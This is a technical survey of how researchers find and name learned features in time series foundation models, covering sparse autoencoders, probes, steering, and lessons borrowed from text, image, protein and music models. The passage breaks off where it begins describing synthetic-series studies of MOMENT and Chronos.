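# Naming what signal models learn: sparse dictionaries and concept directions in models of numeric sequences

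## Concept directions, sparse dictionaries and how features are named in text and images

A numeric sequence model is a neural network trained on ordered measurements, such as hourly electricity load, an electrocardiogram or the vital signs of a patient in intensive care. Researchers have found parts of these networks that seem to represent recurring patterns in the signal, such as a rising trend, a daily cycle or a sudden jump. Finding such a part and working out what it means are separate problems, and the methods for both come from research on language and image models. In those models, a person can look at the sentences or pictures that activate a part of the network and say what they have in common, which is much harder to do with a column of voltages.

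### From measurements to hidden states

A time series foundation model is a numeric sequence model that developers pretrain on many datasets and then use on new ones with little or no further training. The pretraining needs no labels because the training targets come from the series themselves. *Time Series as Language* (2026) lists the training tasks in recent use: predicting the next stretch of a series, reconstructing masked stretches, and forecasting a fixed number of steps ahead. Since nobody labels trends or heartbeats for the network during pretraining, any internal representation it forms of them has no name.

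Measurements first need a form that the network can take in, and according to *Chronicle* (2026) the field has settled on two. One is binning, which the forecasting model Chronos uses. The standard method, according to *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (2025), scales each series by its mean, divides the range into bins of equal width and replaces each measurement with its bin number. In a variant described in *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025), the bins run from −R to R and anything outside goes into the nearest end bin. With R = 3 and six bins, the scaled values 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4 become 4, 4 and 5. An ordinary language-model architecture can learn to continue this string of symbols, but the difference between 0.2 and 0.9 is lost. Real models use far more than six bins, which reduces this loss without removing it; *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based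 Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls it a resolution ceiling.

The bins can differ in width. For magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, *A Systematic Evaluation of Sample-Level Tokenization Strategies for MEG Foundation Models* (2026) favours bins that each hold about the same number of measurements, so that every symbol appears about equally often in training.

The other form is the patch, a short run of consecutive measurements that the model treats as one input unit. A patch keeps its real values, and a learned mapping turns it into one vector. PatchTST introduced the idea for forecasting, TimesFM scaled it to 200 million parameters, and *Zeus* (2026) still describes patches as the dominant choice among time series foundation models. The difference matters for naming features because each internal vector belongs to a single measurement in a binned model but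 to a run of measurements in a patch model.

Those internal vectors, called hidden states, are the numbers a network computes for each piece of input at each layer. Most of the models above are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in which each layer adds to the vector it receives. Attention modules bring in information from other positions in the sequence, so the hidden state for Tuesday at noon can carry information about the whole preceding week. Other modules transform each position's vector separately.

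### Directions, probes and superposition

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, define a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information that one can identify across different inputs. They add that a concept need not have a human name. A concept direction is a direction in the space of hidden states along which, so somebody claims, a named property varies. If φ is such a direction and has length one, the product φᵀh (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) measures how strongly the property is present in the hidden state h. Behind this stands the linear representation hypothesis, by which a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

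h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The best-known early evidence for the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Later work has steered language models along single directions, but has also found concepts that require curved surfaces or several interacting dimensions. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

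The simplest way to find a concept direction is to average the hidden states for inputs that have a property and subtract the average for inputs that lack it. Another way is to train a probe, which is a simple, usually linear, predictor of a known property from hidden states. The probe's weights form a direction. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. A complex enough probe may also compute the property itself instead of finding it in the hidden states, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, compared against probes trained on random representations. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the property is absent, since the hidden states may encode it in a form that a linear predictor cannot detect.

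A probe can also detect only the concepts its maker thought to label. An alternative is to examine the network's individual neurons and see what activates each one. This occasionally works, but more often, especially in large language models, one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation and demonstrated it in small networks. They trained the networks to represent five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition,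 and it causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, which the network has to tolerate or filter out. Rarer features interfere less often because two of them are less likely to be active at once.

An n-dimensional space can fit at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A high-dimensional model can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates slight overlap between them. Each neuron's axis then overlaps with many feature directions, which is why the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things.

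All this remains a hypothesis for real networks. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much to generalise from their toy networks, and the 2026 survey cites work in which neurons with mixed responses arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If hidden states really are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set. Neuroscientists and signal engineers worked on this problem in the 1990s under the name of sparse coding. The modern tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few directions chosen out of a large learned set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models a version that fits in three lines:

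z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the hidden state, with d entries, and b_pre is a learned offset. The autoencoder subtracts b_pre from x, and the encoder matrix W_enc turns the result into n scores, one for each direction. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, giving the activation vector z. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each direction. The autoencoder multiplies each column by its activation, sums the results and adds b_pre back to get x̂. Training adjusts the matrices to bring x̂ as close as possible to x, using a loss that doesn't include concepts or names.

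The full set of n directions is the dictionary. Each entry, with its direction and activation, is a feature, also called a latent or atom. The dictionary is usually several times larger than the hidden state, and the largest that Gao and colleagues trained, on OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million entries. Sparsity refers to k, the number of features allowed per hidden state; published values mostly lie between 32 and 150. Instead of capping this number, older sparse autoencoders added to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). This also shrank every activation towards zero, a distortion that TopK removes. BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, are equally common.

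A sparse dictionary may have far fewer features to name than it has entries, because some entries are dead, meaning they have stopped responding. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their dictionary died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes such a loss, which gives the strongest dead features a training signal by making them reconstruct the error x − x̂ left by the live ones.

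A two-dimensional example shows how sparsity determines which features are active. The dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and the diagonal d₃ = (0.71, 0.71), rounded to two places. Apart from rounding, the hidden state (2.12, 2.12) equals both 2.12·d₁ + 2.12·d₂ and 3·d₃. With k = 1, which allows one active feature, only d₃ can rebuild the state. An L1 penalty would also favor d₃, because its activation is 3, while the activations of d₁ and d₂ sum to 4.24.

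Whether the choice is right depends on what the directions stand for. Suppose d₁ is a rising trend and d₂ a strong daily cycle. A series with both is represented by a single feature, d₃, which then needs a name, while the trend and cycle features both read zero. Using d₃ alone would be correct if the diagonal were a pattern in its own right. Sparsity does not always single out one decomposition. For example, (3, 1) equals both 3·d₁ + 1·d₂ and 2·d₁ + 1.41·d₃, each with two active features. Barez and colleagues discuss this as a problem of identifiability. When dictionary directions lie close together, several sparse sums can produce the same hidden state, so they advise treating a dictionary as one workable decomposition among others.

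A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the learned directions are meaningful either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything by keeping a separate direction for every possible hidden state, but nobody would learn anything from it. There are also wider doubts about sparse autoencoders, partly because they have lost to simpler baselines.

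### Ablation and steering

A feature can respond reliably to something without affecting the model's output. Ablation tests for an effect by setting the feature to zero, leaving the rest of the network alone, and measuring how the output changes. As Liu and Deng note in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), setting the feature to zero amounts to subtracting its direction, multiplied by its activation, from the hidden state.

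An autoencoder never reconstructs a hidden state x perfectly, so passing the reconstruction x̂ to the next layer would change the output even if no feature were edited. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, therefore compute the error x − x̂ first, edit the feature, decode, and add the error back. Any difference in the output then comes from the edit to the feature. Removing any large vector also disturbs a network to some degree, so Liu and Deng compare each feature under test with another from the same layer that is active at the same position and has the same norm.

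An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret. The model may hold the same information in a second feature, or the feature named after the concept may already be zero even though the concept is present, as in the toy dictionary. Barez and colleagues ask for evidence on whether a feature is necessary (removing it removes the behaviour), sufficient (it produces the behaviour alone) and specific (nothing else changes).

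Steering adds a concept direction v to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength, to test whether the output moves towards the concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) scale the added direction by the feature's highest activation on their texts, so α = 1 matches that maximum. From about two million features in a small Llama model, they picked 540 that are each active almost only on one of fifteen languages. Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and affected the other languages relatively little. Adding them could shift generated text into that language. This is fairly good evidence that the groups of features are specific to their languages, but not that each single feature is.

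Steering along one direction may change several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. It can therefore show that the direction influences the output, but not how the model produces that output without steering.

### Names for features in text

Training produces a list of numbered vectors. To name them, researchers working on text start from the top-activating examples, the inputs on which a feature responds most strongly. People used to read these examples themselves, which is still sensible for a few dozen features. For thousands of features, a language model now reads them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic procedure in *Position*. The model receives texts with high activations alongside texts with low ones and writes down what the high-activation texts share.

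Such a description is a guess, and in 2023 Bills and colleagues proposed testing it by prediction. A second language model is given only the description and some new text, and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Gao and colleagues found that a description's score rises when it covers cases in which the feature is active, but falls too little when it also covers other cases. One feature responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description that covered every "stop" scored high. This problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific.

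Predicting a number for every token also takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Paulo and colleagues, replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the second model reads whole passages and decides whether the feature would be active in each. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the description. For example, if the description is about the tight end, a position in American football, a marked "tight end" in a sentence about a player fits, but a marked "about" in a sentence on coaches does not. Scores in that work were typically between 70% and 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Andrylie and colleagues report medians of 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing on their language-specific features.

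Some features can get odd names even when the names are respectable on average. Andrylie and colleagues print the descriptions of two features that their statistic had identified as specific to English. The first description covers idioms, filler words and the structure of dialogue, and the second covers dates, conjunctions and proper nouns, but English appears in neither. The language model that wrote them had been shown only English examples, and nothing in those examples indicated that their shared language was the relevant property.

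This describe-then-predict procedure is still the standard in 2026, but more scores are now used with it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes its descriptions in a structured language instead of free prose, reports clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness as well as detection and fuzzing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these scores are by scoring the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and they count values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Simulation is their name for the score of Bills and colleagues, and the figures are for Apertus-8B, the larger of their two language models.

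| What changes between scorings | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| The language model that writes the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its simulation and detection scores, as one would hope. However, drawing different examples from the same texts removes nearly all agreement about which features have good descriptions. The average scores stay steady, so reporting only an average hides this disagreement. An average detection score may still be informative about a whole dictionary, but a high score for one feature is weak evidence until someone repeats the result on other examples. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only consistency and leave open whether a consistent score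 also tracks meaning.

A feature can also be named from its effect on the output, without looking at examples. A language model ends by comparing its last hidden state with one vector for every word in its vocabulary. Projecting a feature's direction onto those vectors shows which words' scores the feature raises. For one feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the top words are freezer, refrigeration, ice and chilled, so the feature is easy to name. Liu and Deng measured how often the list is that coherent. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models met their criteria, though the share depends on cut-offs that they set by inspection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share is close to zero in the early layers and above half in the last. Features in its early layers align with input words instead, which a projection onto the output cannot reveal.

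They then ablated each coherent feature and, for comparison, its partner of equal norm. Removing the coherent feature changed the score of its top word more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. So when this method yields a name, the feature has a causal effect on the output word it is named for. But the method yields no name for most features in those Gemma models, and it requires a model that outputs words.

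One can also start with a name and look for a feature that matches it. Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a text is positive in tone, and searched the dictionary for the single feature that best predicted each label. This takes little compute and needs no language model. But, as they concede, it assumes beforehand what a natural feature looks like.

### Names for features in images

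Image research began by naming features from a fixed list of labels. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, used pictures in which people had outlined and labelled regions such as a lamp, a patch of grass or a striped surface. It gave each neuron the label whose regions best overlapped the areas where the neuron responded strongly. We can call the list of labels available to a study its concept vocabulary. A neuron that responds to something outside the list gets a poor name or none. Stevens and colleagues also object that one neuron may carry several concepts and one concept may spread over many neurons, as one would expect from superposition.

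Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, represents concepts as directions instead of neurons. A researcher gathers pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the model's hidden states for the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The method then counts how many pictures of a class, such as zebras, would get a higher score for that class if their hidden states moved a small step along that direction.

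In a space of hundreds of dimensions, though, a classifier can find a direction that separates almost any two small sets of pictures, even random ones. TCAV therefore repeats the procedure many times with random pictures in place of the concept, and accepts the result for stripes only if it differs clearly from the results for the random sets. This check works for any kind of data, because nobody has to look at the examples. Stevens and colleagues still class TCAV as correlational. That seems a little harsh, since the score comes from the model's own output, but TCAV only measures the slope at the existing hidden state and doesn't change the state to see what happens.

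Later methods made the vocabulary much larger by using models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to place images and matching texts close together in one space. To label a feature, researchers use such a model to score how well each word in a long list fits each picture in a large collection, then pick the word whose scores rise and fall with the feature's activation. People no longer have to outline regions in the pictures. The names still come from a list, though, and the joint model has to represent both the pictures and the words well.

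Naming features in sparse autoencoders again depends partly on looking at examples. Stevens and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on CLIP and on DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without captions, and named features from the image patches with the highest activations. One CLIP feature responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. A DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest examples in a large general collection were lamps. Anyone who had tested it only on Brazilian pictures would have named it wrongly, so the negative examples and the wider search were as important for naming as the patches with the highest activations.

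They then tested the names by suppressing features. Suppressing a feature for a bird's markings changed the model's species prediction in the way expected from the feature's name. In a model that labels every part of a scene, suppressing the feature for sand or grass removed that label and left the other labels unchanged.

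## Why these naming methods are hard to apply to sequences of numbers

Naming features in text and images depends on five conditions that researchers in those fields rarely have to check:

- A person or a language model can look at the top-activating examples and see what they share.
- A single input unit, such as a word or a patch of a photograph, often means something by itself.
- There are agreed words for most of the patterns.
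- People have already labelled data of the same kind for other purposes, so researchers can compare a feature with labels that owe nothing to their dictionary.
- The model's outputs are words or named classes, so a feature's effect on them can suggest its name.

Numeric sequence models rarely meet these conditions in full, and their outputs are the simplest example. A binned forecasting model ends with a score for every entry in a vocabulary, as a language model does, but the entries are numbers instead of words. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) turned a small language model into a forecaster with 1,024 bins, each about 0.01 standard deviations wide. Projecting a feature onto those bins might show that it raises the scores around 1.2. This would show where the feature pushes the forecast, in units that change from window to window,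 but not what the feature responds to. A feature for a rising trend would be especially hard to name this way, because it should raise the scores of bins slightly above the latest value, and those bins change as the value does.

Input units also give little help in naming what a model has learned. The word "freezer" means roughly the same thing in any document, whereas a reading of 0.7 could be a voltage, a share price or a scaled count of cyclists. A patch of consecutive readings has a shape, and simple shapes have names such as trend, cycle, spike and plateau. But there are few such names, and they vary between fields. Forecasters call a sudden lasting jump a level shift, while economists call it a structural break.

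Image researchers can also draw on labels that other people made. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on a vision model without labels. They compared the features with ADE20K, a collection of pictures in which people have outlined objects. For 26% of the object classes, at least one feature reached an average precision of 0.3 or more, meaning that its strongest responses fell on that class fairly often. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, reached that precision for 8%. The same comparison is hard to make for electricity load, because nobody has outlined the trends. Medical recordings do come with diagnoses, but a diagnosis usually applies to the whole recording, not to the moment when a feature responds.

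Even in text, a feature's name may be accurate only for the data used to choose it. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to analyse answers to economic surveys. He notes that ready-made feature descriptions are usually poor on data unlike the autoencoder's training data, so he has a language model write new ones from the survey answers and tests them on held-out answers. Time series foundation models are trained on data from many unrelated sources, so a feature's top-activating examples could all come from one source and lead to a name that is too narrow.

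Before asking whether anyone can read such examples, we should look at a problem that even a perfect reader would have.

### One segment, several names

Take a quantity that follows a sine wave with a period of 24 hours, and look at nine hourly values centred on its rise:

−0.87, −0.71, −0.50, −0.26, 0, 0.26, 0.50, 0.71, 0.87

These values correlate at 0.998 with a straight line. The best-fitting line climbs by 0.23 an hour and misses none of them by more than 0.05, which a little measurement noise would hide. "Upward trend" and "rising part of a daily cycle" therefore fit equally well. Only a longer window separates them:

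| Window, centred on the rise | Hourly values | Correlation with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 9 | 0.998 |
| 12 hours, trough to peak | 13 | 0.990 |
| 24 hours | 25 | 0.73 |
| 48 hours | 49 | −0.38 |

A longer window shows what the series is doing, but not what the feature responds to. A feature that is active on a rising segment might respond to any rise, or only to rises within a cycle. To tell which, the labeller needs to check its activity on rises outside any cycle and on the parts of cycles that are not rising. The model may also have more information than the labeller, because attention gives it access to earlier days. A feature can therefore track the daily cycle even though its highlighted segment looks like a plain rise.

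Phase, the point in the cycle at which a segment starts, also makes features harder to name. Nine values centred on the peak have a correlation of zero with a straight line, while nine centred on the fall have a correlation of −0.998. A feature that responds to the daily cycle at every phase will have top-activating examples that rise, fall and bend, with no common shape. Averaging them doesn't help, because a cycle averaged evenly over all its phases is flat.

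Each measurement in a real signal also combines several components, such as a trend and a cycle, whereas words in a sentence follow one another. If we add a decline of 0.05 an hour to our sine wave, the nine values still rise by about 0.18 an hour, although the series falls by 1.2 a day. Anyone naming the feature from this segment would get the direction of the long-term trend wrong.

A labeller may also see the numbers in a different form from the one the model receives. Roger and colleagues subtract each window's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so straight rises from 10 to 18 and from 100 to 100.8 over nine hours become the same nine numbers, running from −1.55 to 1.55. A labeller who sees the original values might call one a surge and the other a slight drift, even though the model has received identical inputs. Conversely, a feature could respond to a difference that hardly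 anyone would notice in a plot. If the nine sine values were a whole window, they would run from −1.47 to 1.47, about eight bins away from the straight line at each end.

Any name that refers to time depends on the sampling rate. A cycle of 24 steps lasts a day in hourly data, two years in monthly data and about a tenth of a second in a recording sampled 250 times per second. Unless the model receives timestamps, a feature can detect a 24-step cycle but not how long it lasts, so a labeller who names the feature "daily" is relying on knowledge of the dataset.

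Patch boundaries can hide the pattern that a feature detects. Suppose a series stays at 0 and then jumps to 5, and the model reads it in patches of eight values. The patch with the highest activation shows the jump if it falls inside a patch. But if the jump falls exactly between two patches, both are flat, and the model can detect it only by comparing them. A labeller who sees only the patch with the highest activation would then name a jump feature "constant".

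### How well language models read series and plots

Language models now do most of the labelling in text, so it matters how well they read numbers. Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *BEDTime*, tested 17 models on 46,843 series with matching descriptions. In one task the model had to judge whether a description fitted a series, and in the other it had to pick the right description out of four. The wrong descriptions were the most dissimilar ones available, so both tasks should be easy. GPT-5.4-mini did best, with the following accuracies:

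| Series | One description, from numbers | One description, from a plot | Four descriptions, from numbers | Four descriptions, from a plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices, 12 values | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Artificial, 12 values | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Artificial, 24 to 150 values | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Artificial, 2,048 values | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Heart rates of newborns, 300 values | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
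| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Plots work better than written numbers throughout, and artificial series are mostly easier than real ones. When models choose among four heart-rate descriptions, the wording of the options may hint at the right answer, which would inflate the high scores on this task. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right description 69% of the time, but did no better than chance when judging a single one. ChatTS, a language model built to take in raw series, scored between 0.42 and 0.78 on single descriptions.

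Judging a single description is almost the same task as detection scoring. If the judge is wrong about nearly a third of heart-rate plots, even a perfect description of a heart-rate feature might score only about 0.69, slightly below the usual range for text features. This is a rough estimate, since a feature's examples could contrast more or less sharply than these plots do. Still, a low detection score on signals could result from the judge's errors rather than a poor name.

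*TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on a broader set of 4,125 problems from 14 fields. Given written numbers, GPT-5 correctly answered 75.7% of the questions on basic patterns such as trend and cyclicity, but only 62.1% of those on noise and 61.2% of those on anomalies. GPT-5 also had the best overall score, 55.6%, when given both numbers and plots, though that score includes forecasting and decision problems that a labeller would not face. The models often solved different problems from numbers than from plots, and they gained little from having both. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which asks for written captions, reports that even proprietary models miss numerical details.

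These scores will probably rise with newer models. Researchers already use language models to describe features of a heart-signal model and to label features of a model for intensive-care records. But naming thousands of features takes thousands of calls to a language model, which favours small, cheap models, and the small open models in BEDTime often scored close to random guessing.

One remedy is to give the labeller more than the raw signal. *TS-Skill* (2026), a set of questions about series, gives vision-language models the written values as well as a plot, so they don't have to read every number off the image. *TimeBraid* (2026) goes further in preparing its training descriptions, adding computed statistics, extreme values, trend segments and change points. This should prevent many reading errors, but the labeller will tend to describe the series in the terms it was given, such as change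 points, and can easily leave out a pattern that none of the supplied measurements captures.

### Protein models and their databases

Features can sometimes be named even when people can't interpret the examples. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters, and protein language models learn from these strings without labels. Few people could look at ten such strings and say what they share. Simon and Zou (2024) could still match thousands of features to known biology in *InterPLM* because biologists had already annotated the proteins.

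They trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein model, and expanded its 320 neurons per layer into 10,240 features. They took names for the features from Swiss-Prot, a curated database that records which positions in a protein form a binding site, a structural motif or a functional domain. This gave them 433 concepts. They then checked how well each feature's active positions overlapped with each concept, using 25,000 proteins to find matches and another 25,000 to confirm them.

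Their matching rule is more lenient than it may sound. Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that carry the annotation. Recall, however, is the share of annotated domains in which the feature is active at least once. The two combine into

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and a match requires an F1 above 0.5 in both sets of proteins. One feature responds to just two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the annotated positions, so ordinary recall would give an F1 of about 0.02. Counting by domain gives 1. This is a reasonable way to credit a specific feature, but the name it earns, that of the whole domain, is much broader than what it detects.

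In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, against at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 different concepts and the neurons 15. Simon and Zou also shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the resulting features matched a biological concept, although hundreds still matched individual amino acids. So the biological matches depend on what the model learned, while features for single amino acids can come from the input alone.

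Databases also helped explain an apparent mismatch. One feature was strongly active on a protein that lacked the expected annotation for a motif called the Nudix box, but a second database, InterPro, lists that motif for the protein, so the mismatch came from a missing label. Even so, Swiss-Prot concepts cover fewer than 20% of the features across layers. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a sample of 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict activations on new proteins. The median correlation with the true activations was 0.72, but Claude had Swiss-Prot's information about each protein at both steps, so it was relying largely on what biologists had written.

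The model's outputs are also readable because they are amino acids. Three features respond to glycine at every third position, a pattern found in collagen. Increasing them at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later, while increasing features for glycine in general affected only the position where the change was made. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has since extended the approach to a much larger version of ESM-2. A forecasting model has no fixed alphabet like the amino acids, and nothing like Swiss-Prot exists for its training data.

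### Music, which people can hear

Recorded sound is a series of air pressure measurements taken thousands of times a second, so it is numeric data, like an electrocardiogram. But people can listen to it, and there are large collections of captioned sound.

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on two sizes of MusicGen, a model that generates music. Each token covers about 20 milliseconds, which is too short to recognize anything by ear. So they averaged each feature's activation over whole clips, most of them about ten seconds long, and kept only the features active in 1% to 25% of clips. This left 4,697 features across all their dictionaries.

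To name a feature, they took its ten top-activating clips and collected candidate labels from Google's Gemini, which accepts audio, and from classifiers trained to recognize genres, instruments and the like. CLAP, a model that places sounds and text in one space as CLIP does with pictures and text, then scored how well each label fitted the clips. Some features that they labelled by hand had familiar names, such as taiko drums or Baroque harpsichord, while others, such as bell-like tones with a slow oscillation, were easy to hear but had no established term.

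Eighty listeners then checked the names. Each heard clips for ten features, chose the best label for each and rated their confidence in it. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for labels from the classifiers and 3.19 for labels from Gemini. Confidence isn't accuracy, but for most signals people could not give even these ratings. CLAP is a weaker check because it gave the oldest Gemini model higher scores than three newer ones. Either the newer models label music worse or CLAP does not reliably give better labels higher scores, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge its limitations.

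They also steered the music with single features. Between 15% and 35% of the features tested, depending on the dictionary, brought the output closer to their own top-activating clips. In a listening test, people chose which of three clips best matched an example of the target sound. They picked the steered clip 66% of the time, the unsteered clip 17%, and a clip steered in a random direction 17%. The test used only the 50 features that steered best, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

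Load curves and vital signs are harder to work with than audio because people can't identify what they contain by listening, and few have captions. Some joint models of series and text exist, but human-written descriptions of series are scarce. CaTS-Bench introduced a synthetic pipeline for that reason, and its carefully edited core has 1,746 captions. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) names audio features without captions, by learning linear mappings from features to pitch, loudness and timbre. Properties like these can be calculated from the signal, so the approach can also be used on data that nobody can hear or describe, but it only finds properties that somebody thought to calculate.

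### Borrowing names from text

If a language model can learn to forecast, perhaps some of its features serve both text and series, and the text could supply the names. Roger and colleagues looked for such features. They started with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and fine-tuned a copy of it to forecast binned series. They then compared the two with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two sets of hidden states. Theirs has a shared encoder W and a separate decoder for each model. Leaving out normalisation, it works like this:

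z₁ = TopK(W h₁), ĥ₁ = D₁ z₁

z₂ = TopK(W h₂), ĥ₂ = D₂ z₂

loss = ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖²

Here h₁ is a hidden state of the original model and h₂ is a hidden state of the forecaster. Both pass through the same encoder, so feature 1,712 responds to the same direction in z₁ and z₂, although each decoder may map it back differently. Each layer has its own crosscoder with 4,096 features, 64 of which are active at a time.

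Both sets of training data were series, which the original model received as written decimals and the forecaster received as bins. Roger and colleagues used ordinary text only after training, when they ran 30,000 Wikipedia passages through the original model and the finished encoder. They picked the 30 features that were most often active in both forms of the series, and for each they listed the ten windows and ten passages with the highest activations.

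They present the four clearest pairings of numeric series and text. Feature 1,712 in layer 10 responds to series that jump from a low level to a high plateau, and to passages full of measurements and unit conversions. A second feature responds to volatile series and to accounts of tropical storms, and a third responds to isolated spikes and to naval battles told minute by minute. The fourth responds to missing values, and to placeholders for unknown words and incomplete lists.

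The pairings are intriguing, but they could arise without any shared meaning. The encoder always selects 64 features, even for a kind of input that it never saw in training, so every passage activates something. Every feature that responds to text therefore has some top-ranked passages, and these often share a topic because neighbouring hidden states in a language model tend to come from similar text. The four pairings were also chosen from a larger set, which makes coincidences more likely. If there were 30 candidates from each of the model's 28 layers, that set contained 840 pairings. Roger and colleagues don't report how many equally good ones would turn up by chance. One could find out by shuffling the plots and passages and asking people to match them without knowing the answers.

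Another, simpler explanation for the jump feature is that it responds to written numbers, which appear both in the series given to the original model and in passages about measurements. The feature's top passages concern the timing of planetary transits, currency premiums, wages, the resistivity of americium and the capacity of a fairground ride. All involve quantities, but few describe a jump. The feature was also active in about half of all series windows, so ten extreme examples are weak evidence of what it usually does.

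Roger and colleagues also did not ablate these four features. They ablated whole components of the network instead, and found an attention head and a neighbouring module that matter especially for forecasting periodic series. When they removed five such components together, the most damaged text included some passages with repeated structures, such as lists of awards. They call this evidence preliminary, since many of the damaged passages have no obvious repetition. The result could mean that the model uses some of the same components for text and series, but these ablations don't test what feature 1,712 means. They in fact conclude overall that language training helps forecasting for geometric rather than semantic reasons.

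Even if the pairings were reliable, someone would still have to read the series. The label "Measurements and unit conversions" does not describe a jump to a plateau, and someone had to look at the plots to see the jump.

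## Trend, cycle and level shift: directions found with synthetic series

Anyone who generates a series from a formula knows what it contains. If the formula is a straight line with a slope of 0.7, the series rises by 0.7 per step. Two studies of time series foundation models use this to avoid the labelling problem. They start with a name, such as "upward trend", generate series that fit it, and then search the hidden states for a matching direction. This removes the need to interpret top-activating examples but adds the risk that the direction reflects something else the generated series have in common.

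### Lines and sine waves in MOMENT and Chronos

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, generated all their series from one formula:

y(t) = A sin(2πt/P) + αt + β

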